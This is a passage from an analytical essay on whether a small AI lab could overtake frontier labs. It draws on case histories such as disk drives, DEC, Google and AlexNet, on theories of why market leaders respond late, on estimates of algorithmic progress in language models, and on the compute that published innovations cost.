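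The established makers understood the smaller drives, but their customers built larger computers and had no use for them. This gave Seagate time to grow in a market the leaders were neglecting, with far less money than it would have needed to compete for their customers. Seagate itself fell behind a few years later, when it was late to introduce 3.5-inch drives.

By contrast, the start-up Prairietek led the market for 2.5-inch drives in 1989, but by the end of 1990 Conner Peripherals had 95% of it, according to Shortform's *Case Studies in Innovation*, which summarises Christensen's book. Conner was already selling 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, and those customers wanted the smaller drive too. Prairietek's lead lasted only about a year because an established company's customers wanted what it was selling. A newcomer with a more capable AI model would be in a similar position,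 since the frontier labs' customers already want more capable models.

### Minicomputers and the microprocessor

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) led the market for minicomputers, cupboard-sized machines that served a laboratory or a department. Its VAX-11/780, released in 1977, cost well over $100,000 and is conventionally rated at one million instructions per second. In 1989 Sun Microsystems sold a desktop machine for about $9,000 that ran 12.5 million. Sun's machine did more than a hundred times as much calculation per dollar, largely because a microprocessor, a complete processor on one chip, had replaced whole boards of components.

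That gain took twelve years, and DEC anticipated it. In 1975 DEC sold a small computer built on microprocessor chips, and in 1982 it launched three lines of personal computers. Its sales kept growing until about 1990. But DEC made its money from expensive machines that ran its own software, and every cheaper model competed with them. In 1998 Compaq, a maker of personal computers, bought DEC for $9.6 billion.

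Compaq overtook DEC with help from two large companies, Intel and IBM. Compaq had started in 1982 with $1.5 million of venture capital, when DEC's annual sales were nearly $4 billion. It could start with so little because it bought its processors from Intel, which paid for the chip factories and recovered the cost from many computer makers. IBM, then the world's largest computer company, had launched its own personal computer in 1981 and created much of the market that Compaq entered.

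An AI company can likewise buy chips without paying to develop them. But it still has to pay for its own experiments and training runs, whereas someone else had already paid for the most expensive step in Compaq's business.

### Google and AltaVista

DEC also built AltaVista, which opened in December 1995 and became one of the leading search engines. It ranked pages mostly by the words on them. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, two students at Stanford University, instead used the links between pages. Their method, PageRank, gives page A the score

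rank(A) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ rank(B) / links(B)

where N is the number of pages, d is a constant of about 0.85, and the sum covers every page B that links to A. Each page shares out its own score among the pages it links to, so a page does well if important pages link to it. The computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they settle.

Running the old ranking on more servers wouldn't have produced the same results, so this gain had no obvious equivalent in compute. Brin and Page's prototype covered about 24 million pages when the largest search engines claimed around 100 million, yet people found its results better.

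Google's method of ranking pages by their links was public. Brin and Page presented it at a conference in April 1998, several months before they founded the company. Stanford patented it, but Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist visiting IBM, had worked out another way to rank pages by their links at about the same time, so AltaVista's owners could have pursued something similar. They had little reason to, because nobody yet knew how to make much money from search, and they spent their effort on turning the site into a portal with news, email and shopping.

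In June 1999 Google raised $25 million. That same month CMGI, an internet company, agreed to buy most of AltaVista in a deal worth $2.3 billion. By 2003 AltaVista's next buyer valued it at $140 million. Google has led in search for more than twenty years, even though the 1998 paper was public. Advertising revenue soon let it outspend its competitors on servers, and it could learn from users' clicks. So a newcomer with a better method can use a temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage in resources, if the leaders leave it alone for two or three years.

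### AlexNet and the transformer

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. A photograph counted as mislabelled if none of a program's five guesses was right. The best entry mislabelled about 28.2% of the photographs in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, while AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's result only three to six years ahead of the trend, depending on the measure. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in the previous year and then fell by 9.4, which is nearly four years of progress in one. The larger figure comes from measuring progress as one divided by the error rate, on the reasoning that errors get harder to remove as fewer remain. There had been only two earlier competitions, so there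 was little trend to compare the result with. But it persuaded the field to change its methods, and by the earlier arithmetic even a four-year jump could put a newcomer ahead in AI today.

AlexNet trained for five to six days on two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. Larger companies had enough compute to do the same. Google published a neural network experiment that year that used 16,000 processor cores. The network design and training data were also public. The basic design dated from the 1980s, and the 1.2 million training pictures came from a collection that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had released in 2009. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li recalls that people at the time "did not believe in data" and were working on other paradigms.

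The Toronto group's lead did not last long. In 2013, nearly all the strong entries used similar networks, and a different group won. By then the three Toronto researchers, who had beaten everyone with a cheap experiment, were working for Google. Google, one of the richest companies in the field, had bought their newly formed company within months of their win for a reported $44 million.

Researchers at Google invented the transformer, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it in 2018 in the first of its GPT models. Google used transformers to improve its search engine and described a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but didn't release LaMDA to the public. A chatbot could damage Google's reputation by making things up or, if it worked well, draw people away from the pages where Google sold advertising. OpenAI had no advertising business to protect, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

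Google opened its chatbot to the public in March 2023. That December it announced a model that, by its own account, beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most benchmarks. OpenAI's clear lead therefore lasted about a year, though it has remained one of the leaders since.

OpenAI is the most relevant case, and it was well funded. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly $10 billion more in 2023. OpenAI needed a backer as rich as Google to keep competing, but it took the lead when training a leading model was still cheap. Outsiders estimated that the training run for GPT-3, in 2020, cost several million dollars, which Google could have paid many times over. No company had yet spent billions on training language models, so OpenAI didn't have to overcome a head start in compute of that size.

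### Two bets that failed

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project with the country's main computer makers. They planned to overtake American companies with machines that used many processors at once to draw logical conclusions, and they hoped this would lead to computers that could reason and converse. The project spent roughly $400 million over ten years. Its engineers built working parallel machines, but these had few practical uses, and ordinary computers had improved so much that there was little reason to buy a special one. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

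The project failed because logic programming turned out to be a poor route to general intelligence, so it didn't offer the large gain that is one of the four conditions for a leap. Money and secrecy had little to do with the failure. The project had government backing and announced its plans openly, which prompted the United States and Britain to start large programmes.

Lisp, the main programming language of AI research, ran slowly on ordinary computers because they had to keep checking what type of data they were handling. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies with roots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built Lisp machines, which ran Lisp faster because their processors made these checks while they did the calculation. Symbolics reached sales of more than $100 million a year in the mid-1980s.

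Ordinary microprocessors were then getting about 50% faster every year. Suppose a Lisp machine started out five times as fast as a general-purpose one for the same money and then stood still. Its advantage would have lasted

log 5 / log 1.5 ≈ 4 years

Symbolics improved its machines, but it had to fund that work from sales in a small market, while Intel and Motorola sold processors by the million. By the late 1980s, customers could run Lisp well enough on much cheaper workstations. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

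A newcomer in AI would have the same problem if its method gave it a fixed advantage over methods that the leaders were still improving. Compaq avoided it by using the same processors as everyone else. PageRank's advantage didn't shrink as computers got faster.

### Why leaders sometimes respond late

In most of these cases the leader had heard of the new technology and could afford to use it. It might still have hesitated because of the replacement effect, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A monopolist that introduces a better product partly replaces its own sales. Suppose the old product earns the monopolist $8 million a year, and the new one would earn $10 million for a company that had the market to itself. A newcomer would gain $10 million a year from the invention, but the monopolist would gain only $2 million.

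Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that the monopolist can't count on keeping its $8 million. If it doesn't introduce the new product, a newcomer may do so. Suppose the two would then compete, with the old company earning $3 million and the newcomer $5 million. Acting first is worth 10 − 3 = $7 million to the monopolist, and entering is worth only $5 million to the newcomer, so the monopolist should be willing to pay more for the invention. The result holds generally, because one company that controls a market can earn at least as much as two that compete in it:

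M ≥ D₁ + D₂, so M − D₁ ≥ D₂

Here M is the monopoly profit with the new product, and D₁ and D₂ are the profits of the old company and the newcomer if they compete.

The argument assumes that the monopolist knows what is coming and can be sure of getting it first. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if nobody knows when the research will succeed, and the winner will take most of the market, a monopolist has less reason to hurry than a newcomer because it is still earning profits from the old product. A lab considering an unproven paradigm is closer to this situation.

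*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) tested these ideas using annual records of the disk drive industry from 1981 to 1998. Across the generations of drives, only about half of the established makers ever moved to the next size, and those that did were about two years later than the newcomers. Igami modeled the companies' decisions, estimating how far the old and new drives competed and how much it cost to switch, and then simulated the industry with each incentive removed in turn. The established makers could switch more cheaply than newcomers could enter, and they had strong reasons to act first. Even so, the replacement effect explained at least 51% of their delay.

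Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation gives a different explanation. He argues that good companies keep improving their products for their most profitable customers until the products are better than most people need. A newcomer then sells something simpler and cheaper to customers the leader doesn't want. Its product improves until the leader's main customers switch to it too. The leader could respond, but its managers keep investing in products for the customers who pay best.

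Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested this theory in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They interviewed about 80 experts on the 77 examples in two of Christensen's books. For each example, they asked whether the leaders had been improving their products, whether those products had come to exceed customers' needs, whether the leaders could have responded, and whether they ended up in trouble. Only seven examples (9%) met all four conditions.

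This result counts against the theory less than it seems to. The four conditions held in 69%, 22%, 61% and 62% of the cases respectively. If they were unrelated, all four would occur together in only about 6% of cases. The theory fails mainly because leaders seldom gave customers more than they needed. The experts agreed that the leaders had floundered in 62% of the cases, and this is the outcome that matters most to a newcomer. But Christensen had chosen these cases as examples of disruption, so a typical leader is probably much safer.

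The theory has also made some bad predictions. Christensen and a colleague warned makers of 2.5-inch drives that newcomers with 1.8-inch drives would displace them, but the 2.5-inch drives remained popular and manufacturers stopped making the smaller ones. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) argues that old obligations, changing economies of scale and the laws of probability explain the leaders' troubles better than the theory does, even in the seven cases that fit it. Probability alone can be enough, because if 100 start-ups each have an independent 1% chance of displacing a leader, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

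In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described another reason for failure, which applies even when a company wants to respond. They called it architectural innovation, a change in how the parts of a product work together when the parts themselves stay much the same. They studied the industry that makes machines for printing circuits onto silicon chips, where the leader changed with almost every generation. Kasper Instruments, a leading manufacturer, examined a new machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of its own. The parts were similar, but Canon had understood that they had to interact differently. Kasper's engineers worked in groups that matched the parts of the old machine, and they looked for improvements within each part.

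A frontier lab could make this mistake with a new learning method. Its teams specialise in stages of building a language model, and a brain-like system might look to them like ideas they had already tried. Byrnes believes researchers already know most of the useful parts. If he is right, and they lack only an understanding of how the parts fit together, outsiders might work that out first.

### How much of this applies to AI now

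The replacement effect is probably weak among the frontier labs. Arrow's monopolist could protect its old product by doing nothing, but a lab that holds back a better model will lose customers to the other labs. The labs already replace their own models every few months. Google's hesitation over LaMDA is the best counterexample, but Google was protecting its search business, and ChatGPT had not yet shown the danger of delay. As Alexander says, the labs may still be slow to look for a new paradigm while language models keep improving, but they have much less reason to be slow once somebody else has shown that one works.

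The kind of disruption Christensen describes is easier to imagine at the cheap end of the market, where some customers already have a model that is good enough for their work and would like to pay less. Customers at the top of the market still want more capable AI, so the leaders aren't giving them more than they need. A newcomer might avoid the leaders by starting in a market they neglect, as Seagate did. Byrnes suggests that early brain-like systems could earn money in robotics, which would fit this pattern, although several of the large AI companies are working on robots too.

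The newcomers in these cases rarely depended on secrecy. Brin and Page published PageRank, AlexNet's ingredients were available to everyone, and OpenAI built on a paper from Google. They gained time because the leaders saw the method and didn't act on it. Leaders are less likely to ignore a public method now that so many companies and investors are looking for the next advance in AI, so a newcomer today might need to keep its method secret.

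The leading labs' existing assets would also be more useful to them than DEC's were. DEC's sales force and software were of limited help in selling cheap personal computers. A frontier lab's chips can train almost any kind of neural network, so the lab would lose its compute advantage only if a new method ran badly on those chips.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is the capital a newcomer needs. Compaq began with $1.5 million, Google became the best search engine on perhaps $25 million, and the AlexNet team spent about $1,000 on graphics cards. None of them had to match the leader's spending to show that its product was better. In AI, a newcomer has to beat models that cost billions of dollars a year to develop. If its method works as cheaply as Byrnes expects, it could still do this on a start-up's budget, and it could then grow rich, as Google did, unless the labs noticed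 and responded first. If the method shows its advantage only in large training runs, the newcomer will first need someone to pay for them. Microsoft backed OpenAI when a leading model cost several million dollars to train, and a newcomer now would need far more.

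## How large algorithmic gains in AI have been

Researchers have tried to measure how much compute better methods save, and whether the saving depends on the size of the training run. Their results help show how likely anyone is to find a method good enough to make up for a fiftyfold compute gap.

Researchers usually evaluate a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute rises, and it never reaches zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. To measure a new method's compute-equivalent gain, researchers train models with the old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁵, the gain is 3.

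Such experiments get very expensive at the size of a modern model, so most estimates of the overall rate of progress come from models that companies and universities have already published. Researchers collect the models' release dates, compute and test scores, and fit a formula that separates the effect of more compute from the effect of newer methods.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a known formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) trained on D pieces of text:

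L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the loss that never goes away, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Ho and his co-authors assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text, and that this effect grows by a constant percentage every year. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, which is

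2^(12 / 8.4) ≈ 2.7 times a year

People usually round this to three times a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to gains of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain over the whole period at roughly 22,000 times. Image recognition seems to have improved about as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a halving time of nine months for it, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

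The formula treats all labs as equally good at any given date, although some have better methods and data than others. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, accepts that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of what his own paper estimated.

Customers don't pay for low loss, and most tests of useful skills soon become too easy to separate the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale of capability for 179 models. They described each model by

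capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is how good the methods are. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 a year

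This answer is very sensitive to k, because if extra compute does little for capability, better methods must have done more. Using only the Llama 2 models gives about 4 times a year, using only the Llama 3.1 models gives about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. A more direct method in the paper tracks the smallest amount of compute that has reached a given capability, and gives about 10 times a year, with individual results from 2 to 400.

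Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, used the direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of several levels of capability, fitted a trend line to the successive models that had reached it with the least compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year according to the median trend, and by a factor of 60 according to a weighted average. He forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

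Scher calls this catch-up progress. It measures how quickly others can reach a capability level with less compute after someone has first reached it, and those followers may have distilled the first model. A newcomer trying to overtake the leaders has to improve on the best methods in use, which is harder, so the catch-up figures overstate how quickly it could progress.

The direct method also depends on which model reaches a level first. Grok 3, from the company that is now SpaceXAI, was the first to reach one of Scher's levels. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but methods hadn't improved that much in a week. A critic objected that the whole result was due to inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Scher recalculated without those two models and got an average of 44 and a median of still 16, and the critic withdrew the claim.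 But the average remains fragile, because the level that Grok 3 reached first implies a 30,000-fold improvement per year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found much slower progress over nearly the same years when they counted only improvements that all developers shared. They compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or about 3.5 times a year. Over the whole period, however, the least compute with which a major developer reached a fixed low score fell fiftyfold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Even models from the same company could differ about fortyfold in efficiency after allowing for their release dates, so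 looking for the model that used the least compute at each date will pick out the extremes.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of the best models | about 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | no figure |
| Scher | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast) |
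| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, personal guess | about 10 | 2 to 50 |

The last row is Ho's own guess. It includes post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason. The earlier estimates mostly leave this stage out because companies publish little about its cost. Reports for governments draw on different parts of this literature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives gains of 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, gives 3 to 60 times.

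### Looking for the individual improvements

If methods really improved by a factor of 22,000, it should be possible to list the improvements. Gundlach and colleagues tried to do so by running ablations on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. An ablation removes one improvement from a modern model to measure how much more compute the model then needs.

Each improvement had a small effect. A newer activation function, the formula that determines how strongly each artificial neuron responds, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A better way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, a better rule for adjusting the parameters during training by 1.67, and a change to how and where the network rescales its internal numbers by 1.87. Different schedules for slowing the learning changed the result by less than 5%.

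The savings also overlapped. The separate results for four improvements implied a combined 3.55-fold gain, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, they measured only a 1.33-fold gain. For the full change from an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, to a modern transformer, the separate results implied a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and his co-authors compare reversing an improvement to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might work worse there than in the Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much the newer engine contributed.

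They added published estimates for three improvements that are hard to test in small models. Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, was worth about 2. Better training data was worth about 3, and better ways of cutting text into pieces about 1.6. The total is then

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

which is 290 times too small to explain a gain of 22,000.

### Gains that grow with compute

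The missing gains may appear only in larger runs. The older data couldn't confirm this or rule it out. In 2024, Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of extra compute changed over the years, and these fit the data about as well as the one they chose.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the idea by training LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, older data-centre chips. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a better loss of 4.4. But when they compared the modern transformer with an early one that lacked most of the later improvements, the compute saving hardly changed with size.

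They then subtracted the part of the loss that never goes away, which they put at 1.9, and fitted a power law to the rest. For a training run with compute C, the remaining loss was

LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

early transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089

The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the transformer uses compute C and the LSTM needs g times as much to reach the same loss. Then

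39.7 × (gC)^−0.067 = 74.9 × C^−0.089

and solving for g gives

g = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1 / 0.067) × C^(0.089 / 0.067 − 1) ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.328

If the two exponents were equal, C would drop out and the gain would be the same at every size. Because they differ, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
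|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 29 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |

Only the first two rows are close to the range of the experiments. The last row uses the budget that Gundlach and his co-authors treat as typical of a notable model in 2023. If the formula also held for extremely small runs, the LSTM would be the better method below about 3 × 10¹² FLOP.

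The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake about how to use extra compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of it on making models larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. The two recipes give similar results at moderate sizes but differ more in large runs. Gundlach and his co-authors calculated that the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 budget, assuming that developers had followed the old advice, which is unclear for many models.

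Their reconstruction of the whole gain then has three parts. Switching from an LSTM to a transformer that followed the 2020 advice was worth 352, the correction was worth 3.7, and everything else was worth 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The paper's unrounded total is 3,360, or about 2.1 times a year. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, which add. The transformer and the correction together were worth 1,309, so their share is

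log 1,309 / log 3,360 ≈ 88%

The switch to the transformer makes up 72%. The reconstruction falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. This gap could come from better data, smaller improvements that nobody tested, or errors in either number.

Scale-dependence makes a yearly rate of progress harder to interpret. Gundlach and his co-authors consider a series of transformers that all use the same methods but grow larger every year. These models seem to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but they show no progress when compared with a simpler transformer, because their advantage over it stays twofold. A newcomer's competitors already use transformers, so this kind of progress would give the newcomer no advantage over them.

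The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 compute budget is more than 100,000 times larger, so a small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimated total gain. When the researchers changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that point fixed, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

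The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in all of these variations, so that finding is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain. It still depends on the LSTMs having been trained well. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might reduce the transformer's advantage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that past progress mostly favoured large runs, but these experiments are too small to support so strong a claim.

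Some independent evidence exists at intermediate sizes. Gundlach and his co-authors estimate that the transformer's gain was about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets, compared with 60-fold in the 2024 estimate by Ho and his co-authors. Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain for runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes the Chicago group's work, in which Josephson took part. The group divided improvements into compute-independent ones, which already help in small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until the model is large. In a model with 165 million parameters, three compute-independent improvements together gave a gain of 3.5. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent improvements, above all the transformer, account for perhaps 99% of the total gain over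 the years.

The group mostly relied on published papers to decide which improvements were compute-dependent, and didn't train models at several sizes to check. The transformer doesn't quite fit their definition of compute-dependent, because Gundlach's group found that it was already several times better than an LSTM in very small training runs. An improvement can therefore grow with scale and still show up in a small experiment.

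### Better data and other sources of progress

Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm to overtake language models, examines these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks people use "algorithmic progress" for five different things. The first is improvement in the learning algorithm itself. He estimates that such improvements, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have raised training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.

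Developers have also enabled models to handle much longer texts, which he considers important but can't quantify. They have adapted their programs to particular chips, which might make a careless first version 20 times faster. But these speedups are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, and engineers have to repeat much of the work for each new generation of hardware. The fourth source is better training data. The last is new abilities, such as reasoning at length or understanding images, which a single efficiency figure doesn't capture.

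Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000, but costs only $73 to train. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might break down as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (adapting to the chips) × 8 (data) = 600

He chose these numbers to see whether his account was plausible, so they aren't measurements. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the saving is a hundredfold in seven years, or a little under twofold a year.

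Other writers also attribute much of the progress to data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he sees signs that real algorithmic progress, including new architectures at DeepSeek and Google, has begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared improvements in models with improvements in training text since GPT-2. The 2019 text came from web pages recommended by Reddit users, while newer collections draw on the whole internet and use trained programs to select the most helpful text. Patel and Han found that better text accounted for most of the gain, but they call it naive to conclude that most AI progress from 2019 to 2024 was simply better data engineering.

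Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress multiplied efficiency by about 4 each year. Byrnes thinks Amodei may be counting some hardware improvements twice. For example, when a lab buys more chips, problems connecting them might reduce the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers restore it to 60%, Amodei might count that as a 1.5-fold gain, even though the lab is only making normal use of its new chips. But Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model, and Amodei knows about unpublished methods that neither Byrnes nor Gundlach's group could count.

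Byrnes cares about this history because it bears on an older dispute over how quickly researchers can make a new approach efficient. One view is that they soon get close to the best efficiency their hardware and data allow, and the other is that they need thousands of person-years to find many separate improvements, which together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. He thinks language models weakly support the first view. If he is right, a newcomer is unlikely to find a fiftyfold gain by refining the transformer, but a small group that discovered a new paradigm might make it efficient quickly.

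### What a sudden gain is worth

The earlier figure of 3.6 years of progress for a fiftyfold gain assumed that methods become three times as efficient every year. For a gain of G and a yearly improvement of r times, the general formula is

years = log G / log r

At three times a year, a tenfold gain is worth log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years and a hundredfold gain is worth 4.2. The answer changes a great deal with the rate:

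| Ordinary progress per year | Tenfold gain | Fiftyfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 8.8 years | 14.9 years | 17.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.0 year | 1.1 years |

The first row uses Byrnes's estimate for the learning algorithm alone, and the last uses the higher of Scher's two figures for catch-up. For a newcomer with a secret method, the relevant rate is how fast the leaders improve without it. If they improve tenfold a year, they could make up a fiftyfold gain in less than two years.

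A scale-dependent gain is worth a different number of years of progress depending on the size of the training run. If ordinary progress is threefold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM on the fitted curves was worth about three years at 10¹⁷ FLOP and more than six at the 2023 compute budget.

Few individual improvements have come close to a fiftyfold gain. Amodei says frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests, though they cost more to run. The transformer's gain was somewhere between 20x and 77x in its early years, which makes it the only one of these improvements that might have made up for a fiftyfold compute gap. It came from Google, which was already one of the leaders.

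Mixture of experts may belong higher on the list than Gundlach's group placed it. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, cites two later papers on the technique. One estimates a 7-fold gain for runs of 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. The papers disagree about the size of the gain, but both find that it grows with compute.

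Forethought also warns against using the past rate to predict the future. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, it calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every 7 months as compute grew. Progress could be faster than the 13-month figure if compute stopped growing today, because larger runs may make new kinds of improvement possible, leaving more to find at today's scale than there was at earlier ones. In that case, the transformer's record would be a poor guide to how many fiftyfold gains remain, and some of them might reach their full value only in runs that no newcomer can afford.

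## Whether a small lab can find and prove a large gain

A small lab can afford to test an idea in a small model. Showing that the idea still works at the size of the leaders' models is expensive, because one training run at that size can cost tens of millions of dollars. A small lab could therefore find a large gain but be unable to prove it without a rich backer.

### What published discoveries cost

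In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Both were among the best open models of their time, meaning models that anyone can download, and their developers described them in detail. Barnett listed 36 innovations in how these models and their predecessors learn from text. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for a short time.

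FlashAttention and ZeRO show why it helps to measure both the total computation a project used and the speed of its hardware. FlashAttention speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares the pieces of a text, by moving less data in and out of the chip's memory. A university group developed it with 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, on hardware about as fast as two and a half H100s. ZeRO, from Microsoft, divides what a model needs in memory among many chips. It doesn't change what the model learns, so a few training steps were enough to check it, but showing that it worked across many chips took hardware about as fast as fifty H100s.

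| Innovation | Year | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla correction | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | no figure |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | no figure |

The last row is a method that trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once, and it took more compute than anything else on the list. At the mid-2025 price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, its experiments would cost about $260,000. Those in the transformer paper would cost about $30. (Chips rarely run at full speed, so the real bills would be perhaps two or three times higher.)

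Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. They could have developed about half with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half with no more than eight H100s, though not exactly the same ones. FlashAttention would have been possible under either limit, but ZeRO only under the first. Barnett thinks these figures overstate the effect of a limit, since researchers could have used less compute or run their hardware for longer.

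The innovations that needed little compute are mostly old. In Barnett's full list, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP to develop, but none of the eight from 2024 did. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold, so the typical cost nearly doubled every year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That much compute would cost about $700,000 at 2025 prices, which a funded start-up could still afford a few times.

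A lab with enough compute to make a discovery may still not make it. Companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations, and most of those companies were large. Universities produced the other seven, only one of which took more than 10²¹ FLOP. One exception is rotary position embedding, a way of representing word order that both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use. It came from Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company that was never among the leaders, and took about 10²⁰ FLOP.

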